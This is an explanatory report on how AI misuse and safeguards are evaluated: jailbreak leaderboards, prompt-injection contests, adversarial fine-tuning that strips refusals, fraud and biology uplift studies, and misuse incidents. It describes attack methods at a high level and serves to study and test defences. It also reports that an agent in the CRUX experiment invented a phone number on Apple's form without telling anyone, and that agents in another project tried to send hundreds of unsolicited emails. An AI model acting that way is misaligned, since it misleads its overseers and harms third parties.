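Evaluators can't always add new automated attackers to a standard test. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse, so others cannot repeat the attack when a new model appears. The only reproducible adaptive attacker they found had very little success, even against older models. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a weak attack that others can reproduce and a strong one that only its developers can run.

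### Who chooses the harms

In all these tests, the organisers chose the goals and attackers searched for ways to achieve them. The second contest even specified the exact action the agent had to take. A participant who showed that the same agent could do something worse would have earned nothing for it.

The organisers expanded the list of harms based on their own concerns. CAISI added the theft of large amounts of data to AgentDojo, the 2025 contest introduced new harmful behaviours each week, and the second contest added the requirement that the user not notice the attack. Repeating the contests can reveal new ways to cause the listed harms, and sometimes a weakness that probably matters for unlisted harms too, as with the attacks that worked in 21 scenarios. But it doesn't let participants add a harm that the organisers have overlooked.

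Kurakin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing goals at random. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request, which need not be harmful. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might have to record someone's vital signs. A model therefore can't rely on recognising a familiar crime. If it refused such instructions regardless of their content, it would probably also resist many harmful goals that nobody had listed.

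Tests with random goals can also miss some weaknesses. Kurakin and colleagues always took the attacker's goal from a different field of activity than the user's task, which may make it easier for a model to notice that something is wrong. The second contest deliberately used harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an urgent email as read so that the user would miss a deadline. A model that refuses to record vital signs while booking a tutor could still mark that email as read.

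## Minimum safeguard standards built on fixed attacks

Adaptive attacks find weaknesses that fixed ones miss, but fixed attacks are well suited to setting a minimum standard for many companies. Every developer faces the same test, so the results don't depend on how inventive a particular team of attackers was. The evaluator can also rerun the test on each new model with little extra work. If an outside body supplies the attacks, a developer can't improve its result by using weak attacks on its own filters.

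Misuse is another reason for minimum standards, because a criminal refused by one model can try another. The least protected of the leading models therefore matters a great deal. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced a public ranking of safeguards in July. FAR.AI adds that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. That comparison can show improvement, but not whether the model meets a common standard.

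### How the AI Security Leaderboard works

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the test behind FAR.AI's ranking. The test uses 360 attacker goals, which are harmful requests that a model should refuse, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and half have an openly harmful purpose. Language models drafted most of the goals, and outside experts reviewed the technical half.

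The attacks come from a taxonomy of 67 building blocks. FAR.AI adapted most of these from papers, code repositories and online communities, and rewrote them because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The blocks can form more than 100 million attacks, too many to test, so FAR.AI used 1,500 static ones. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from combinations that tend to work in practice.

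An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million trials for four models, so FAR.AI screened the attacks first. Each one had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before FAR.AI tested it on all 72 requests. The first screen rejects few universal jailbreaks, since an attack with a measured success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

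FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably obtain usable help in the five domains. The 75% threshold makes "reliably" measurable.

### Two models held and two did not

Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
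|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A test without jailbreaks would have missed most of this difference. When FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one request.

In the first screen, Fable 5 and Sol ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high one, but this difference is unlikely to explain why only Fable 5 and Sol resisted the attacks. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium level should have put those two at a disadvantage.

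More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But the expert and the random search had most success against the same models in the same domains. Cheap automated testing can therefore locate a developer's weak spots, even if it understates how easily a skilled person could exploit them. The expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the random search, so we can't tell from their agreement what a tester with complete freedom would have found.

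The dollar figures are less dependable than the ranking. FAR.AI announced a cost of $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, while Timm and colleagues estimate $206 with a method that accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. When they varied the method's assumptions, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,200 figure is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing. It reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is stronger.

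Biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. One likely reason is that developers have put their strongest filters on biology. Gemini's interface blocked nearly all the plain biology requests before the model could answer, but none of the plain cyber requests.

Errors by the automated judge may also have contributed. In a hand-checked sample, it missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, because the judge identified ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but these errors still make the biology result less reassuring.

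Judge error is less likely to explain the clean results of Fable 5 and Sol. People also checked 100 attacked responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### What a pass leaves open

The leaderboard excludes attacks that adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic. They acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks stop making progress. They left them out because each dynamic attack needs a fresh search against the live model, which FAR.AI could afford for a handful of requests but not for hundreds of requests and many kinds of attack. It chose broad coverage and has put off dynamic attacks to a later version.

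FAR.AI's announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, because the test leaves out some jailbreak methods and domains. Failing it means the model is open to attacks that other companies' products already resist.

A system can pass and still have many undiscovered jailbreaks, even among attacks made from the 67 building blocks. If none of the 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the true rate of universal jailbreaks could still be about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million possible attacks. A criminal may not need a universal jailbreak either, since one that works on a tenth of requests is enough if it works on the request they need answered.

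A model could also pass by refusing everything. Fable 5's interface blocked all 360 plain requests, as FAR.AI wanted, but the test included no harmless requests to show whether the same filters also obstruct legitimate chemists and security engineers. Blocking legitimate users is a real risk when developers add more layers of protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combined seven safeguards around an older open-weights model and measured a false-refusal rate of 83%. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another fixed test of safeguards, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports both kinds of error. A minimum standard could do the same with little extra work.

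The leaderboard also doesn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped anyone. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale that could partly address this for cyber-attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to discover and use. The draft was open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advised against relying on it before then.

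### MLCommons's safety and jailbreak tests

MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, has taken a similar approach to safety with a family of benchmarks called AILuminate. Under the rules for the 2024 version, anyone who published results could not train on the test data or change the system prompts, weights or safety features of the systems they advertised. Such a change could leave customers with a different system from the one that was graded.

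The MLCommons safety benchmark is still at version 1.0. According to MLCommons, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones per language, covering 12 categories of hazard. The hidden prompts determine the official grade, so developers can practise without seeing the final test. Each test is a single prompt and response, so the benchmark does not cover harms that develop over a conversation.

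Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. A system is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable responses as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, which is fewer than 0.1% unacceptable responses. Relative grades are convenient for comparing products, but a buyer can't tell from "Good" how much harm to expect without knowing how often the reference system fails.

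A separate jailbreak test measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. It first sends 1,200 public prompts without any attack, then adds hidden prompts designed to get past refusals. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* has the latest results found, covering 39 systems. Under attack, 29 systems fell by one grade, six fell by two, and four kept their original grade. No system scored above "Good".

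These results agree with FAR.AI's finding that safety in ordinary use poorly predicts safety under attack, but they are less useful in practice. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems and tested mostly open-weights models, so customers can't use the results to choose a product. It also says that the judge's error rates are too high for important decisions. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in early 2026, but in June it still described version 0.5 as a draft on its website.

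FAR.AI doesn't need a rule against submitting a specially prepared model, because it tests the services that developers already sell. But the successful attacks will no longer be held out in later rounds, because FAR.AI, like the organisers of the hijacking contest, gave them to developers so that they could fix the weaknesses. FAR.AI can draw new combinations from the 100 million, but developers may have trained against their building blocks.

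### The objection from adaptive attacks

The main objection to such a standard is that defences that score well against static attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* found this when it re-tested published defences in 2025. CAISI's earlier hijacking test showed a similar pattern, with the attack success rate rising from 11% to 81%.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a small open-weights model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. On average, the strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time when static and 41.8% when adaptive. They measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for some of the gap.

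Newer commercial models share this problem to some degree. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, some of which draw on attacks from its open competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A test that sends a prepared attack only once would probably miss some of this weakening.

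The objection is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof of security, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a failure. If a model fails against an attack written without studying that model, an attacker who does study it can use the same attack or find a better one. FAR.AI says the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks take about fifteen minutes to find with an ordinary web search, so even an unskilled attacker might manage it. A pass is also better evidence of security against unskilled attackers, who are likely to copy published methods, than against a well-funded team.

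### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

Likelihood ratios can express the difference between the two results. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all models are weak, meaning a skilled attacker with $20,000 could reliably get harmful help from them. The other half are strong. On a new static test, 60% of the weak models and 1% of the strong ones fail.

A weak model is then 60 times as likely to fail as a strong one, so a failure raises the odds that the model is weak from 1:1 to 60:1, or from a probability of 50% to 98%. A pass lowers that probability only from 50% to 29%, because 40% of weak models and 99% of strong ones pass, a ratio of about 0.4. The table adds two more invented cases.

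| Test | Weak models that fail | Strong models that fail | Chance that a model is weak after a failure | Chance that a model is weak after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New static test | 60% | 1% | 98% | 29% |
| Same test after developers train on it | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Adaptive test by specialists | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

Once developers have trained on the static test, nearly every model passes whether its safeguards are weak or strong, so a pass is almost useless as evidence that a model is well protected. A failure is still strong evidence that it is not, so an evaluator can keep using an old set of attacks to identify badly protected models long after that training.

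The argument depends on strong models rarely failing. In FAR.AI's test, the judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of unsuccessful responses as successes, so its mistakes alone could almost never make an attack look like a universal jailbreak. A false alarm could more plausibly come from a model that gives confident but useless answers. Some of the chemical and explosives requests might also have legitimate uses, although the tested models classified all but one of the 360 requests as ones they should refuse.

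The adaptive test gives much better reassurance in this example because it catches 90% of weak models, but a real team may catch fewer. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one of their safeguards, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and responses, cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 74% to 3%. A different adaptive attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, still succeeded 19% of the time. Specialists who tried only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the protection.

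## Tests of help with fraud and biological weapons

A model can comply with a harmful request without helping anyone, because its answer may be wrong or no better than a web search. Jailbreak tests mostly count how often models comply. Four other designs are meant to measure more directly how much a model would help a person: a scripted conversation about fraud, a set of biology questions, a developer's attempt to retrain its own model for harm, and a laboratory trial with novices.

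Researchers call this help "uplift". If a person completes a harmful task with probability q₁ when they have the model and q₀ when they have only other resources, the uplift is the difference q₁ − q₀, or the ratio q₁/q₀. According to the Frontier Model Forum, uplift studies typically compare a group that has the model with a control group that doesn't. Of the four designs, only the laboratory trial had a control group. In the others, evaluators score a model's answers and have to infer how much those answers would help.

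### A fixed script for fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI developed with law enforcement and policy experts. It covers romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive to trick employees. Each scenario has versions for an unskilled criminal, a technically skilled one and an organised group. A script contains twelve requests, two for each of six stages of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims.

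The scenarios, wording, order and scoring are fixed. The requests stay the same whatever the model replies, whereas a real fraudster would rephrase a request after a refusal. The fixed design lets AISI change one thing at a time. It wrote every script in two versions, one openly criminal and one that asks for the same information under an innocent-sounding pretext, such as preparing a security presentation.

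AISI ran the scripts on 14 models, and an AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures whether the answer contains material a criminal could use directly. Information access measures whether it offers more than an ordinary web search.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (refusal, or generic information) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 (draft that needs work, or better-organised information) | 5.9% | 25.0% |
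| 4–6 (ready-to-use material, or detailed guidance) | 5.6% | 7.5% |

For the web-search baseline, experts judged what a search would probably find without anyone running the searches, a limitation Mai and colleagues acknowledge. The second column therefore doesn't measure uplift over a search engine.

The innocent-sounding scripts drew more help than the openly criminal ones, raising the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The gap was widest for identity theft, where information access rose from 1.25 to 2.39. Mai and colleagues conclude that splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts gets more help from a model, but the openly criminal scripts split the crime into the same twelve requests, so the comparison shows only the effect of hiding the purpose. To measure the effect of splitting, AISI would also need a version that asks for everything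 at once. During development, two requests per stage produced fewer refusals and more detail than one, which is slight evidence that splitting has an effect.

### Willingness and ability in the fraud scores

A refusal scores 1 no matter how capable the model is, so the scores mix willingness with ability. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" versions, fine-tuned to remove their refusals. One of these, a small model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest predicted actionability score under innocent framing, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. Sonnet could almost certainly write better scam messages than the small model could, so its low score mostly reflects caution.

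AISI did not test a leading model without its refusals, so the results are good evidence about how well safeguards resist a criminal who makes little effort, but weak evidence about how much a frontier model could help if its safeguards failed. Mai and colleagues also tried simple jailbreaks in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). These had almost no effect, but the researchers warn that more sophisticated jailbreaks would probably work better.

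The AI Security Institute's public summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most harmful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures do not support this for the two uncensored models. These models gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers but made up only about one in fifteen of the model configurations. If every configuration had an equal share of the runs, they produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers, and models with their original safety training produced the rest.

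Criminals were already using innocent-looking requests to get harmful help before AISI wrote its scripts. AISI took the characteristics of its scenarios from databases of real incidents and asked law enforcement experts to check them. The test turns a known method of misuse into a fixed procedure that AISI can repeat on later models to see whether safeguards against that method improve. Mai and colleagues accept that the scripts may not suit future models or new criminal techniques. The test also covers only text, although many reported AI frauds involve fake images and video.

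### What a biology question set measures

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) contains 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and why experiments go wrong. Specialists with doctorates wrote and reviewed them. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no others. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024.

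The scoring is so strict that experts do badly as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reports that a score of 33% is higher than the median expert's, even though the experts answered questions in their own fields. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 open-weight models, all above 33%. Kimi K3 scored highest at 59.3%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max at 59%. Reflection's own Beam scored 48.5%, and the weakest model scored 43.2%.

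The questions, answer format and scoring rule are the same for every model, and no model may use tools. Each model uses its developer's recommended settings and its highest level of reasoning. A fixed format can still cause needless errors. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring software recorded their valid answers as missing until Reflection corrected for it. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a low score can also reflect caution. Five of the models scored within half a percentage point of one another, the value of a single question, so their order means very little.

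### Why a high score does not establish practical help

The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that MBCT scores do not show whether a model can complete a laboratory procedure or improve a user's work. Whoever writes a test question has already noticed a problem, selected the relevant facts and listed the possible explanations. A novice whose experiment fails may not know which details matter or be able to tell a good answer from a confidently stated mistake, and also has to carry out the advice by hand.

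A low score would not be very reassuring either. The experts who scored around 33% can presumably run experiments, so practical competence doesn't require a high score. The test therefore doesn't meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition for a reassuring proxy.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) added human users to several such tests, including the MBCT. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so people sometimes failed to obtain or recognise the best answer available. Participants had 90 minutes for a set of 40 MBCT questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The study is strong evidence that models help novices answer difficult biology questions, but because every task was done on a computer, it doesn't show whether models help with laboratory work.

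### Retraining a model to do its worst

Question sets usually test a model as its developer released it. Users can download an open-weight model and change it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its safeguards are much easier to remove than a closed model's. In adversarial fine-tuning, a developer tries to anticipate such changes by training its own model to be as dangerous as possible and then testing the result.

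The best-documented example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss before it released the model's weights in August 2025, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice to test against a specific kind of attacker instead of one with unlimited resources.

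The researchers could choose the training data, methods and tools, but the final tests and comparison models were fixed. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag hacking tasks. They held out the professional-level hacking tasks for the final tests.

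One biology test consists of long written questions about biological threats. The version of gpt-oss intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the original version would not have learned how much it knew.

The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, including repeated sampling and training on successful solutions, never added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks.

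### What OpenAI concluded

The version of gpt-oss retrained for biology scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal benchmark but one, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk threshold. The retrained model was generally slightly more capable at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to release it.

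As with any open protocol, the retrained model's scores were only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous biology text filtered out of the original training data. Filtering may also be less effective than it seems. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that specialised biology models can retain harmful knowledge after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

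OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models it was compared with, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk from models already available. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could take open-weight models past a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large change from earlier ones.

### Adversarial fine-tuning in 2026

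The practice now has wider support. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing an open-weight model. But it is hard to find a direct successor to the OpenAI study in which a developer reports such results for its own 2026 flagship model.

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, outside researchers Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four defences that alter a model to make harmful retraining difficult. They changed one part of the attacker's set-up at a time, such as the training data or the method of adaptation. These changes substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the model relearned the harmful skill almost as well as an unprotected one. Most of the experiments used image models, so the evidence about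 language models is more limited.

Their results are a good argument against using a single standard recipe for adversarial fine-tuning. If a developer builds a defence against that recipe, the model may pass the test but remain easy to retrain with a slightly different one. A fixed recipe could still identify models with no effective protection, much as old jailbreaks still identify badly protected chatbots.

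### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do practical biology. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial for eight weeks between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

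The organisers fixed the tasks, the equipment and the criteria for success. They registered the main endpoint, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial began. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Hong and colleagues later relaxed one success threshold because of practical constraints, but before they learned who had been in which group.

Participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, write any prompts they liked, upload photographs and repeat a task as often as time allowed. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial tested capability more than safeguards.

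Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance could produce. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis that combined evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. But they chose this method after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the registered endpoint would have been.

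### What a trial of this size could detect

Active Site planned for a large effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. On that assumption, it needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference. The tasks were much harder than expected.

The table shows what the trial could have detected, given that only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

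| True effect of having models | Completion rate with models | Chance that the trial would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success double | About 12% | 36% |
| Odds of success triple | About 17% | 73% |

If models had doubled the odds, the trial would have had an almost two-in-three chance of missing the effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would have needed roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many. The result is good evidence against the very large benefit the organisers had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling. Doubling the number of novices able to make a weapon that could kill many people would be a serious change.

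Participants mainly used models from mid-2025, the generation that included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

The participants were not expert users of language models. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The trial averaged results over the methods its novices used, whereas an open protocol reports the result of the best method. The average is the right measure for predicting how much an ordinary novice would benefit, but a determined person could benefit far more after months of practice.

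### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the low completion rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that were the whole explanation, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the explanation against the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks.

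In one task, participants had to make choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical stage. But many had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

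The models' advice had often been wrong, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also cope better with badly written prompts. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current systems, but these improvements don't establish how much more often novices would now succeed. The 29 people who made the right choices may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case fewer of the others would have succeeded with better advice.

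Rodriguez and colleagues worked at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. SecureBio had already taken a position on the subject. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that governments should not rely on inexperience to keep people from misusing biology. But the reanalysis is based on what participants wrote down at the time, so other researchers could check it against the same records.

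### Cost, skill and unforeseen routes to harm

The four designs differ greatly in cost, in whose skill affects the result, and in how likely they are to reveal an unexpected danger.

| Design | Main cost | Whose skill matters | Chance of revealing an unforeseen route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scripts | Expert time to write and check them | The script-writers | Very low |
| Biology questions | Expert time to write and check them | The question-writers | Almost none |
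| Adversarial fine-tuning | Specialist staff and a great deal of computing | The people retraining the model | Some for new methods, little for new goals |
| Laboratory trial | Participants, staff and laboratory space | The participants | Some for new methods, little for new goals |

Both fixed tests are cheap to repeat. Running the full MBCT three times on a model requires 600 answers, and software can score them all. The laboratory trial used about 23,000 hours of participants' time. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, that would cost about $460,000 before staff, equipment or materials. Developers release new models far more often than anyone could afford to run such a trial.

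If OpenAI's researchers had been less skilled, gpt-oss would have looked safer than it was, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing. A record of failed methods, as in AISI's elicitation checklist, would help them notice. A laboratory trial doesn't need exceptionally skilled testers, but its result applies only to people like its participants, and a trial of trained biologists could have given a very different result.

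None of the four designs lets anyone search for a new kind of harm. The biology questions are multiple choice, so a model can't describe an original and dangerous idea in its answer. The fraud scripts allow free text, and an answer can score 5 for information access by offering novel insights. But an automated judge assigns the score, so AISI would learn what was novel only if a person read the answer.

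Fine-tuning rewards a model for doing well at the chosen tasks. It may lead to methods that the researchers had not considered, but it does not reward finding a different harm. Participants in the laboratory trial could also find new ways to use a model for their assigned tasks. If 1% of novices would find a particular way to use the model, the chance that at least one of the 77 would do so is about 54%. Someone would then have to notice it in eight weeks of conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues published their reading of those records more than a year after the trial ended.

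## How new kinds of misuse came to light in an experiment and two incidents

New forms of misuse can also come to light outside the tests described so far. In 2026 researchers asked an AI agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, which suggested that spammers could do the same. In 2025 Anthropic found a spy group using Claude to break into organisations. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model over a reported jailbreak. A fixed or an open protocol might have revealed each problem earlier.

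### An agent publishes an app

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment in a project called CRUX. The researchers asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published. Many benchmarks already test coding, so they were more interested in the publishing process. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and take the app through a review lasting several days.

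The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that can operate a web browser and keep working for days. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They counted the run as a success if Apple published the app, and recorded every time a person had to step in. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. They also did two dry runs, which they stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

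The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to decide, and the app is now in the store. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find login details it already had. It asked for help, then found a stored key and carried on.

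When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking for help, and Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers discovered the fake number only when they read the logs. They had told the agent they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission cost only $25. The agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had reached a decision. During the wait, without being prompted, it found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. A spammer wouldn't need to check so often, so each extra submission would cost closer to $25 than to $1,000.

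Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple's security team four weeks before they published, and they advise app stores to prepare for automated spam. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot, so Apple's review evidently lets some careless work through. The evidence about spam is still indirect, because the agent submitted one harmless app, and people had to set up the developer account and approve the release. A spammer would need many accounts, and Apple might notice hundreds of similar apps.

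An ordinary coding benchmark doesn't include Apple's forms or reviewers, so it could not have shown that an agent can get through this process. Designers could simulate the forms, but they would have to guess what the reviewers accept. But the researchers chose the task with spam in mind, so the experiment showed that a misuse they had foreseen was feasible. The surprise was the invented phone number, which a test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed.

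### The case for open-world evaluation, and its limits

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world" for evaluations built on long, realistic tasks, usually in the real world, that researchers run a few times and study in detail. The term describes the setting of a test rather than the freedom of its testers, so an open-world evaluation may involve little elicitation. In CRUX, for example, the researchers mostly kept OpenClaw's default settings and did not search for the method that worked best.

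Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because developers can train a model on any task precise enough to score automatically. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail at a CAPTCHA or a usage limit that has nothing to do with the skill being tested. A person can clear such obstacles in one long run but not in hundreds. If an agent can do something today with help and a generous budget, many people may soon be able to do it cheaply, so one success can give institutions time to prepare.

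But one success is little evidence of reliability. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%. At $25 per attempt, each published app would cost a spammer $50 to develop if half the attempts succeeded, but $500 if only one in 20 did. That difference could determine whether spam would be profitable, which can't be settled from the CRUX result.

Kapoor and colleagues also accept that such tests cannot rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models. Repeating the test later does not solve this, because the environment changes. For example, Apple may revise its forms, and future agents may find the published account of CRUX online and copy the method.

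Reading the logs also has limits. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers may overlook something important. Kapoor and colleagues published their logs so that others could check them. Researchers who read the logs only after a run also can't stop an agent from causing trouble, as when agents in AI Village, another open-world project, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch for trouble during the run.

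### The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002

CRUX allowed the researchers to warn Apple before anyone was known to have exploited the weakness. By contrast, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that was already under way when the company detected it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

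The group used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools, but built software that connected them to Claude Code and coordinated several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, whereas people had closely directed the work in cases Anthropic reported earlier that year. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work.

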